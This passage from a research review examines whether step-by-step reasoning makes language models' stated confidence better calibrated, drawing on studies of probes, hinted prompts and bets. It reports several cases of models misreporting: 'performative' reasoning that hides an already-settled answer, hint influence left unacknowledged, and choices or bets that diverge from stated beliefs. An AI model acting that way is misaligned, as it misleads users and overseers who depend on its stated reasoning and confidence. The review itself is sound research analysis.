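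Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable answers to trick questions, often because the model didn't state its answer or confidence in the required form. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that a model may be more likely to miss the required form when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look too confident. If the share of unusable responses also varied with the instructions, the four rows cover different sets of questions.

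Some individual answers do look like commitment. The model wrongly said that "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, and it gave this answer with a confidence of 1.0 both without reasoning and after a few sentences of reasoning.

To prevent overconfidence, Hiremath and Hiremath propose stopping the reasoning once stated confidence exceeds an independent estimate of accuracy by more than, say, 0.10. The estimate could come from letting the model finish five times from the same point and counting how often it reaches the same answer. They haven't tested this rule, and they note that it fails when the model makes the same mistake all five times. The rule also returns the stated confidence that triggered the stop, even though that confidence is too high by its own test. Reporting the estimate would make more sense.

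### How first guesses shape the reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, provide better evidence for commitment. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They measured the probability that the model assigned to each option before any reasoning, then had it reason and answer.

The most detailed analysis covered Mistral on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions. When the model strongly favoured one option from the start, its reasoning was shorter, focused more on that option and less on why the others were wrong, and more often ended with the same answer. When it had no strong initial favourite, its answer depended more on its reasoning.

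They also gave each model another model's reasoning for an answer that differed from its own first guess, using only reasoning that seemed sufficient to settle the question. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral adopted the answer supported by OLMo2's reasoning 83% of the time when its own first guess was weak, but only 51% when it was strong.

Sticking with a strong first guess can be justified. An ideal Bayesian that starts at 0.95 should rarely change its mind, and even a thousand words of its own reasoning may give it no reason to. Sticking with the guess would be a mistake if answers with an initial probability of 0.95 were right only 70% of the time and the reasoning didn't correct that overconfidence. Wan and colleagues found that reasoning often failed to correct confident wrong answers, but they didn't measure calibration, so we can't tell how much of this persistence was unjustified.

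The persistence also varied with the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning raised OLMo2's accuracy from 24.4% to 52.8% and Llama3's from 29.1% to 48.0%, so these models must have abandoned many of their first guesses. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's accuracy fell slightly with reasoning, from 71.1% to 69.0%. Working through an algebra problem produces new results that can contradict the first guess, whereas a common-sense question mostly requires recall, and the model may recall mainly what supports its guess.

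Reasoning can improve accuracy more when the model is given the relevant facts. On StrategyQA, where yes/no questions depend on facts that the question doesn't state, reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 points without the facts and by 7.4 points with them. Llama3 also gained more with the facts, but OLMo2 gained slightly less.

### When confidence means predictability

*The Cost of Reasoning* gives an example of why the probability of the eventual answer can rise just as fast when that answer is wrong. A model looks at a picture, misjudges a 2-inch measurement as 3 inches, and reasons towards "3 inches". Once its working has reached that figure, it is almost certain to write it as the answer. The probability then reflects how predictable the answer is from the working, and is little evidence of whether the working is right.

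The researchers tested this explanation by hiding every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. They measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. On questions about pictures that need outside knowledge, the score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Hiding the answer raised it to 0.48, while hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. On mathematics problems, the score was 0.52 without reasoning and 0.12 with it, and hiding the answer raised it only to 0.20. Reasoning can make an answer predictable without stating it, since anyone who reads "17 + 25" can predict 42.

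The study also tested two other ways to measure confidence. One asks the model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The other has the model answer ten times and counts how many responses give the most common answer. The table shows how step-by-step reasoning changed calibration error and single-attempt accuracy for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Questions about pictures | Accuracy | Error of answer probability | Error of yes/no report | Error of agreement |
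|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% to 76.2% | 0.061 to 0.170 | 0.198 to 0.260 | 0.143 to 0.103 |
| Outside knowledge | 55.9% to 52.1% | 0.199 to 0.270 | 0.330 to 0.382 | 0.227 to 0.217 |
| Expert-level exams | 38.1% to 46.0% | 0.485 to 0.525 | 0.528 to 0.384 | 0.528 to 0.336 |
| Mathematics | 63.6% to 70.4% | 0.214 to 0.224 | 0.326 to 0.233 | 0.242 to 0.135 |

Across four models and four sets of questions, the same reasoning raised the calibration error of the answer probability in 13 of 16 cases but lowered the calibration error of agreement in all 16.

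The yes/no report is the closest of the three to the reports in this account, and its error fell in 10 cases and rose in 6. In 13 of the 16 cases, the error and accuracy moved in opposite directions. We would expect this from an overconfident model whose confidence changes less than its accuracy. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking longer about the question, because the reasoning prompt also had the model think about its confidence before saying yes or no.

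Agreement across ten attempts improved as a measure even where accuracy fell, probably because separate attempts can reach different conclusions. The drawback is that measuring it requires all ten attempts.

### Evidence that the reports improve

Yoon and colleagues make the strongest case that reasoning improves the reports. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The reasoning model had the better Brier score in all 36 comparisons and did better on every calibration measure in 33 of them.

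The three exceptions were all in AUROC, and Yoon and colleagues trace them to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model usually reported 95% confidence when the answer it worked out was among the options, but when it wasn't, the model picked the closest option and reported 85%. The missing answer was evidence of a mistake, which made the model's reports look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they would on an open question.

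Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1-0414 and R1-Distill both had better Brier scores than their non-reasoning relatives despite getting fewer answers right. Both also had a higher AUROC (0.749 against 0.720 for R1-Distill), so their reports were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, these models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. The training could have taught a model to use a wider range of numbers, which would help even if it reasoned briefly. Comparing Qwen3 with its extended thinking on and off avoids this problem, because both settings use the same model. But the published figures for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical in every column to those for another model, QwQ. This may be a copying error, so the comparison can't establish whether longer reasoning improves the reports.

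The experiment in which Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning short is more informative because it follows the same model on the same questions, so differences in training or question difficulty can't explain a change in calibration. The reasoning models' calibration improved gradually as they reasoned further. The non-reasoning models showed no significant trend, and some got worse. Part of the improvement in the reasoning models could still come from the interruption itself, which may distort the early reports.

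The content of the reasoning mattered too. When Yoon and colleagues removed passages in which a model explored alternatives or backtracked, calibration got much worse. Telling models to reason explicitly about their confidence helped only a little. Non-reasoning models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of such exploratory reasoning.

This fits the evidence on first guesses. In the commitment model, every added sentence tends to support the current answer. The most helpful passages in these experiments were ones that could count against that answer, such as the point in the Cleisthenes trace where the model considered Pericles. A long argument for one answer can have as many words as a comparison of several, so length is a poor measure of how much useful checking a system has done.

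### More thinking about what experts believe

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with an adjustable thinking budget, the same questions with different budgets. They report that larger budgets made the model more overconfident, and that beyond a modest budget, extra thinking helped little or made the results worse.

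This is a better way to vary length than comparing different models, but the researchers were measuring something else. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of the statements in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked the model to guess the hidden label. They counted a model as overconfident if it rated the statements higher, on average, than the IPCC had.

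A model can be overconfident in this sense and still estimate accurately how reliable its answers are. Suppose it gives each guess a 50% chance of being right, and its wrong guesses are all "high" for statements that scientists labelled "medium". If half of its guesses are right, its 50% estimates are perfectly calibrated. Yoon and colleagues would give it credit for this, while Lacombe and colleagues would still count it as overconfident.

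The task also provides little information to reason from. An IPCC label depends on how many studies support a statement and how far they agree, and a model can't work that out from one sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without search, guessed 48.7% of the labels correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that did no extended reasoning, got 45.0%. With 300 test statements, that difference could be due to chance. Three educated people who weren't climate experts averaged 36.2%.

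Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% right when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may matter more than the amount of reasoning. That is plausible, but this test probably exaggerates the benefit of search. The IPCC prints the label at the end of each statement in a public report, so a model that finds the original sentence has found the answer. Most questions that need a forecast have no published answer to find.

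They ran the same kind of test on 1,053 substances and other exposures that an international agency had classified by how likely they are to cause cancer. This extended the test beyond climate science, but the model still had to reproduce an expert judgement.

### Harder questions take longer

Systems tend to write more when a question is hard, so a researcher who sorts traces by length may be measuring mostly difficulty rather than the effect of reasoning.

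Suppose half of a system's questions are easy and half are hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones right whether it writes 500 or 2,000 words. It gets 30% of the hard ones right with 500 words and 50% with 2,000. When it chooses the length itself, it writes 500 words on easy questions and 2,000 on hard ones. For simplicity, suppose it always reports a confidence of 0.80.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score |
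|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the system kept to 500 words | 90% | −10 points | 0.10 |
| Traces the system took to 2,000 words | 50% | 30 points | 0.34 |
| Every question limited to 500 words | 60% | 20 points | 0.28 |
| Every question given 2,000 words | 70% | 10 points | 0.22 |

The bottom half of the table shows that longer reasoning helps. The top half, which describes the same system, seems to show that long reasoning causes errors and overconfidence, but only the bottom half shows what would happen if a user changed the reasoning budget.

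*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) reports a result that probably reflects this problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked through 300 school arithmetic problems step by step. Zhao calculated a confidence for each step from the average probability of its words, and compared it with whether the final answer was right. The calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

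The model's calibration error may have risen as it worked only because the average covered different solutions at later steps. Solutions had about five steps on average, so only the longer ones had an eighth. Whether a solution's final answer is right doesn't change from step to step, and Zhao says that average confidence hardly changed either. If confidence also stayed the same within each solution, nothing else could have raised the error.

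The numbers fit this explanation. At the first step, confidence was about 0.81 and the model got 63% of the problems right, a gap of 0.18. If confidence was still about 0.81 at the eighth step, where the error was 0.312, only about half of those longer solutions were right. The trend across the eight steps wasn't statistically significant in Zhao's test.

After each reasoning step, Zhao had the model complete the solution five times and measured how much the five answers disagreed. Zhao's main result is that when disagreement never rose from one step to the next, 68.8% of final answers were right, compared with 46.8% of the rest. The total fall in disagreement didn't predict success. In larger tests, accuracy with and without this steady pattern was 93.2% and 81.7% for school arithmetic, and 63.7% and 30.4% for harder competition problems.

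A long solution has more chances for disagreement to rise, so length could explain part of this too. The link remained after Zhao adjusted for length, but the study couldn't fully rule out difficulty. In three repeated runs of the arithmetic test, the gap averaged 9 points, compared with 22 in the original. A reversal is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. The Cleisthenes trace fell and recovered, and its answer was right throughout.

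### Long and short attempts at the same question

A researcher can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) compared 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Mallappa tested a popular method called DeepConf, which measures the model's confidence in each word it writes, averages this over stretches of 2,048 tokens, and uses the lowest average as the score for the whole attempt. On competition problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.585 for telling right attempts from wrong ones, while preferring the shorter attempt gave 0.715. On school problems, the score gave 0.625 and preferring the shorter attempt gave 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, the remainder was no better than guessing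 on either set.

The lowest average tends to fall as an attempt gets longer, even if overall confidence doesn't change, because a longer attempt has more chances to reach a low average. Mallappa checked this within single attempts at competition problems. When the part examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74. When the tokens were shuffled, it fell by only 0.15, so most of the fall came from slow drifts in confidence that a long average doesn't smooth out. The lowest report in a trace may also fall if a tester takes more checkpoints.

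Shorter attempts at the same problem were more often right, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that writing more caused the errors. An attempt may be long because it went wrong and the model wrote more to correct it. In that case, cutting it short would remove the chance of a correction.

To measure the effect of the budget, a researcher has to set it herself or choose it at random, and compare the same questions across budgets. The comparison must include attempts that reach the token limit. In Mallappa's data, 17.7% of attempts at the competition problems reached the 8,192-token limit. Mallappa reasonably left out those without an answer when testing the confidence score, but a user with a fixed budget would have to count them.

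A larger budget can also be used for more attempts instead of longer ones. On the competition problems, a single attempt was right 78.6% of the time, while the most common answer among all 16 attempts was right 92.0% of the time. The share of attempts that agree also serves as a confidence report, and in the vision-language study, reasoning improved this measure most reliably.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

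Reasoning usually raised accuracy on problems that a model could work through, such as algebra and the trick questions, but often helped little on questions that depend on recall. Models tended to remain overconfident, even in studies where their calibration improved.

The sharpest disagreement is between Yoon and colleagues, who found that calibration improved during reasoning, and Lacombe and colleagues, who found that it got worse with larger reasoning budgets. Yoon and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, and the models' reasoning could reveal a doubt or an error. Lacombe and colleagues asked a model to guess how sure a group of scientists was, and it had little to reason from. The studies also used different models and different ways of varying the length of reasoning, which may also have contributed to the disagreement.

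*The Cost of Reasoning* conflicts less with Yoon and colleagues' findings than its title suggests. The probability of the answer's words got worse most consistently, but Yoon and colleagues didn't use that measure for their reports. When the vision-language models judged whether their answers were right, the results were mixed and mostly followed accuracy.

Hiremath and Hiremath came closest to the comparison a user would want. They gave one small model the same 47 trick questions under several instructions about length and asked how sure it was of its answers. Reasoning appeared to reduce overconfidence, mainly by producing more right answers, but the test was too small and narrow to establish this for reasoning models in general. A larger study would need to measure how much reasoning the model does, include several kinds of question, and make sure every response includes a usable probability.

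### Forecasts of real events

All of these tests used questions with known answers. Forecasts of real events, such as whether a bill will pass, are a stricter test because the system's reasoning can't affect the outcome. If the Brier score improves with a larger reasoning budget, the reports must have improved.

Longer reasoning may only make a system's reports more confident. Suppose a system forecasts whether bills will pass. After 500 words of reasoning, it reports 0.60 for half of the bills and 0.40 for the rest. After 2,000 words, it reports 0.80 and 0.20 for the same two groups. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second pass, the reports get a Brier score of 0.22 at both lengths, because the underconfidence of the short reports and the overconfidence of the long ones are the same size.

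Without any more reasoning, a tester could improve on either score by changing the short reports to 0.70 and 0.30, which would score 0.21. The longer budget's reports should therefore have to score better than the short budget's reports after recalibration, with the correction fitted on one set of bills and tested on another. If they do, the extra reasoning has probably found something that distinguishes one bill from another. For example, if the system could divide the bills into one group with an 80% pass rate and another with a 20% pass rate, its honest reports would score 0.16.

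The tester also has to separate the effect of extra thinking from that of extra evidence, because a system with a larger budget and a search tool will probably run more searches. She can give every run the same articles, all published before a chosen date, and change only how much the system may write. Repeating the test with more articles would then show how much of any change in the reports comes from thinking, how much comes from evidence, and whether a system needs to think for longer to use the extra evidence. It would also help show whether new data explain why He and colleagues found entrenchment while Akke and colleagues found overreaction.

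Human forecasters are a comparison for cases where news arrives over time. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first judgement or make rare, large changes.

These people could read the news between forecasts, so their frequent changes may reflect how closely they followed events. The forecasters who made small changes also tended to start with better forecasts, which needed less correction. Many small changes are therefore a sign of skill, but copying them wouldn't make a forecaster more skilful. If A moved from 0.50 to 0.90 in forty steps of 0.01 instead of two larger steps, it would look more like a careful human forecaster, but its final forecast would be no more accurate.

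A tester could look for the same skill in a language model by giving it dated batches of news about each bill and asking for a new report after every batch. By varying how much the model could reason before each report, she could see whether longer reasoning helped it tell important news from unimportant. A system that benefited would change its reports slightly after most batches and substantially after a decisive vote, and its Brier score would improve at each stage.

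## Whether the stated numbers are the beliefs the system acts on

A's reports on the bill rise from 0.50 to 0.90, but its belief may not have changed. A may have favoured 0.90 from the start and written 0.50 because careful analyses usually open with a cautious number. Neither the scores nor the predictability tests can rule this out, because they use only the reports.

To find other signs of what a system believes, some researchers study the network's internal state as it writes. Others give the system a decision to make and check whether its choice fits the belief it stated.

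### Answers that are settled before the text shows them

As a language model processes each word, it produces many internal numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as the model's final answer.

In *Reasoning Theater* (ICML, 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from the first part of their reasoning. They did this in three ways: they used a probe, they cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once, and they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. Gemini named the option the reasoning seemed to be heading for, or answered "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

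The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the reader could name the answer. On the science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Averaged over the whole reasoning process, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68% of the time on GPQA-Diamond.

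Boppana and colleagues also compared how fast the methods improved during the reasoning. The table shows the average difference between the reader's rate of improvement and that of the other two methods. A value of zero means the text reveals the answer as fast as the model settles on it.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
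| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the difference almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved for GPT-OSS. *Chain-of-Probe* likewise reports that reasoning often seems unnecessary, especially on simple tasks.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model is already strongly confident in an answer but keeps deliberating in the text without disclosing that confidence. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option over 90% before the model had written anything, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's top answer was at first one that fits Python 2. It changed at about the point where the model noted that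 the question concerned Python 3.

The probe predicts which answer the model will give, not how likely that answer is to be right, so these results don't show that a stated probability is false. A student may know that she is going to write "Canberra" and still think she has only a 60% chance of being right. Boppana and colleagues didn't ask the models for probabilities, so they had no stated confidence to compare with the probe.

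The reader was instructed to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, which probably accounts for some of its delay. A probe can also find information that the model isn't using. The forced answers partly address this objection, because they show that the model could already produce the answer when asked.

Checking rarely made much difference on the recall questions, though a model that has settled on an answer might still have good reason to check it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. The later reasoning also changed few results on the science questions, where stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

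Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when the text changed course, for example with "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. They say such moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief, but that claim is too strong for a difference of about two to one.

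The timing of reconsiderations was inconsistent too. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on the science questions, and the results changed with the jump size and number of steps Boppana and colleagues chose. A "Wait" in a single trace is therefore weak evidence that the model's belief changed at that point.

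### What an interruption measures

Most researchers can't train a probe on a commercial model, because they can't see its activations. It is easier to interrupt the model's reasoning and ask how confident it is in the answer. Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) did this with logical problems in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They hoped to find out which parts of the reasoning influenced the answer and which only sounded plausible.

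An interruption can change the number it is meant to measure. Suppose A has just listed three reasons the bill will pass and is about to list the reasons it won't. If a tester forces a report at that point, A may give 0.90, because it has listed only the favourable reasons. If A had known it would have to report halfway, it might have considered both sides first and given 0.60.

Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the second half of the reasoning, forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions became worse at predicting the final answer, while the probe became better. They suggest that a model interrupted in the middle of a calculation may give an answer that fits the calculation instead of the one it believes.

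A tester can instead let the model finish many times from the same point and count how often it reaches each answer. Sosis tried both methods in preliminary experiments on older models with up to 14 billion parameters and no reasoning training, using simple arithmetic questions with three answer options. When a model had originally got a question right, new continuations nearly always reached the right answer too, even from early in the reasoning, except with the smallest model. But when Sosis forced an answer 60–80% of the way through, the models did barely better than at the start.

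The results differ so much because continuations estimate the chance that the model eventually succeeds, while a forced answer shows only what it can conclude at that point.

Sosis's probes also couldn't predict the answer until the model had nearly worked it out. This needn't conflict with the results for DeepSeek-R1, since the arithmetic questions required reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model got 42% right without it and 83% with it. A probe may also miss a belief that the model has, and Sosis's probes read the activations for only one token at a time. When Boppana and colleagues tried a probe of that kind on DeepSeek-R1, it predicted 32% of the answers, compared with 88% for one that combined activations from the whole text so far.

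### Whether the text guides the answer

Reasoning may still change the answer a model initially favours. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* compared eight models' answers to five sets of multiple-choice questions before and after reasoning. Most of the questions were common-sense and analytical ones on which earlier research had found little benefit from reasoning.

The results depended on how the models had learned to reason. *Distilled* models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, changed their initial answer in 65% of cases. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning changed it in 24%, about the same as ordinary models with no special training in reasoning (25%). However, the reinforcement-learning models corrected more mistakes than the ordinary models.

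The probability of the eventual answer likewise stayed mostly flat in the ordinary models, while in the distilled ones it often rose sharply near the end. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which produced the Cleisthenes trace, is one of the distilled models, so its reasoning probably influenced its answers more than most models' reasoning does.

A flat line could mean that the model only justified an answer it had already chosen, or that it considered and rejected the alternatives. The line also doesn't show whether the text gives the real reasons for the answer. To test that, the researchers added a misleading hint to some prompts, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

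In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose during the reasoning whether or not the text acknowledged the hint, so reasoning can influence an answer without disclosing the reason for it. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, this probability was high from the start, even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint, so reasoning can also include the real reason for an answer and still have little influence on it.

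Researchers can test the influence more directly by changing the reasoning text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added mistakes to a model's reasoning or paraphrased it to see how the model's answers changed. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separated the effect of the reasoning text from the effect of the model that used it. The text accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the model accounted for more than 80% of the variation in how the remaining options ranked and how much probability each received.

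The first figure is compatible with the results of Boppana and colleagues, who could often predict the answer before the text revealed it. A text that argues for B will lead almost any model that reads it to answer B, even if the model that wrote it had settled on B before the first word. This influence therefore doesn't show that the model that wrote the text needed to write it to reach B.

The second figure matters for scores that cover every option. In the question about Australia's capital, reasoning might lead a system to choose Canberra without improving its estimate of whether Sydney or Melbourne was the next most likely. The final answer would then reflect the reasoning, but the probabilities of the other two cities would mostly reflect the system's earlier assumptions.

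### Beliefs that change as the context grows

A system's later reports depend on more text than its earlier ones do, and the added text can affect its beliefs in ways nobody intended. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that the beliefs a model shows in its responses and actions may change silently as text accumulates.

This is hard to test with ordinary questions, because a model that changes its answer after reading more may be inconsistent or may have corrected a mistake. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option counts as correct. Switching options can't make the model's answer more correct, so the test can measure whether its belief stays the same as the context gets longer.

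In one study, size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text did, but those models also made more logical errors. A system can therefore keep the same belief throughout its reasoning and still reason badly about it.

When the added text contains real evidence, a system should change its belief. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, studied this case with 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and recorded the probability of diabetes that each model's answer implied. They then revealed the other measurements and recorded the probability again.

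For six of the seven models, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, even though the models had more information when they gave it. Pal and colleagues also asked the models how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The average squared gap between this figure and the model's own was between 0.06 and 0.25. A model that missed by about 24 percentage points every time would average 0.06. Some of the gap may come from the models estimating the likelihood of the measurements poorly, as most people would.

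### Comparing reports with choices

If a system acts on the beliefs it states, they should help explain its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with four medical tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same information and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Because the conversations were separate, the stated number couldn't influence the choice.

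Their main test checks whether the reported probability includes all the information about the patient's condition that affects the model's choice. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the condition. These reports are perfectly calibrated. But suppose the model diagnoses the condition in 40 of the patients, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. Its decisions evidently used information that its reports left out. Someone who saw the decisions could replace 0.30 with 0.50 for the first group and 0.17 for the second, which would improve the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18, or by about 13%.

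Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained information missing from the reports. Adding the choice gave an average improvement of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the others, though the margin of error included zero for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The improvement was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for children with fever, at 2%. Recalibrating the reports didn't remove this improvement, because recalibration can't separate patients who have the same reported number.

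GPT-5 averaged 4.9% with high reasoning and 6.2% with minimal reasoning, so extra reasoning made little difference to how well its reports matched its choices.

Their other test checks whether choices move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. A model should become more likely to choose actions that are better for patients who have the condition. The test works even if the tester doesn't know how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. The models clearly passed in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama on fever. The other six results were borderline.

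Passing both tests doesn't prove that the reports are beliefs. A system whose reports and choices are random passes the first test, because its choices contain no information. A system that deliberately misreports its beliefs could pass both tests if it also adjusts its choices to match its reports.

#### Bets on real questions

Pal and colleagues used bets instead of diagnoses. They asked seven models for the probabilities of events in 366 open Metaculus questions, then gave each model a market price and $100 to bet with. A model should bet on an event if it believes the event is more likely than the price implies, and against it otherwise.

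Across all belief measures and betting goals, no model bet in the direction of its reported belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most models understood the task. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at unfair odds, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side.

Unlike the prompt that asked for a probability, the betting prompt included the market price and an instruction to form an independent estimate, and it let the model reason before betting. The price alone shouldn't make a model switch sides. If a model first gave 0.70 and was then shown a price of 0.45, it might reasonably lower its estimate to 0.55, but it should still bet on the event. But the reasoning could make it switch. A model that gave 0.40 after little reasoning might reach 0.60 while working through the bet, and then the stated probability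 and the bet would reflect its beliefs at two different moments. A tester could check this by asking for the estimate behind each bet.

An apparent conflict between a model's beliefs and its actions may come from a poor measure of belief. In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than uncertain ones. A score of 1 means that models always became more likely to defend an answer as confidence rose, and −1 means that they always became less likely to. On SimpleQA, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured its confidence by word probabilities, but 0.64 when they measured it by how often 100 repeated answers agreed.

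Good calibration didn't guarantee that a model would bet in line with its reports. The correlation between calibration and this consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the setup. With only seven models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

A tester could apply the same idea to a trace by copying the run at each checkpoint and offering the copy a bet. Suppose the market price for A's bill is 0.70 and A has $100. For one of the betting goals in Pal and colleagues' study, a simple formula called the Kelly criterion gives the best bet. A should bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on the bill passing if its belief p is above the price m, or a fraction (m − p)/m on the bill failing if p is below m.

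| Checkpoint | A's report | Bet if A believes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.50 | $29 on the bill failing |
| Halfway | 0.60 | $14 on the bill failing |
| End | 0.90 | $67 on the bill passing |

If A's bets followed this pattern over many bills, its reports would at least describe the beliefs it acts on. If it instead bet $67 on passage every time, only its reports would have changed.

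### When a score needs the reports to be beliefs

One response is that testers should score the reports because those are what users receive. Someone who stops A at the first checkpoint gets 0.50, and she is no better off if A's private estimate was 0.90. The Brier score of the report is 0.25 either way. Weather services are likewise judged on their published forecasts, without anyone needing to know what the forecaster thought.

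The opposing response is that if A had settled on 0.90 before it wrote anything, a smooth rise from 0.50 is no evidence of how it reasoned. A supervisor who mistakes the rise for careful weighing will trust the conclusion too much, and rewarding the rise in training may only teach the system to reveal its answer more slowly.

The first response is right about the value of a report to someone who makes her own decision, but it isn't enough when the system also makes decisions. Suppose an agent reports a well-calibrated 0.30 chance of success but acts as if the chance were 0.95 and keeps spending its owner's money. The owner needs to know what the agent will do as well as whether its number is accurate.

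Two of the five views, scoring the final report and scoring every report, work even if the reports aren't beliefs, because they measure how good the numbers are for the people who receive them. The proofs that honest reporting is best refer to a belief, but a tester can calculate and use the scores without assuming that the system has one.

The assumption that the stated numbers are the system's actual beliefs matters for scoring improvement only if the score is meant to give credit for thinking. If the baseline is a market price, a gain shows that the final report was better than the price, whatever the system believed. But A's gain of 0.24 is measured against its own first report, so it shows that thinking helped only if 0.50 was really A's belief at the start.

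Predictability tests can find faults in reports without assuming anything about beliefs. But concluding that A's *reasoning* is entrenched requires assuming that the stated numbers are the beliefs A acts on. Suppose A settles on 0.90 or 0.10 at the start of each question without saying so, while the numbers in its text move gradually from 0.60 to 0.90 or from 0.40 to 0.10. The slope is positive even though A's beliefs never changed. He et al. and Akke et al. both used judges that read the text, so their results could partly reflect when the models disclosed their beliefs.

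The standard for limited computation depends most on what the system has worked out internally. Under this standard, a stated probability of 0.11 that 7,387 is prime is acceptable because the system hasn't yet done the divisions. If a probe showed that the system had already found the factor 83, the same answer would no longer be acceptable.
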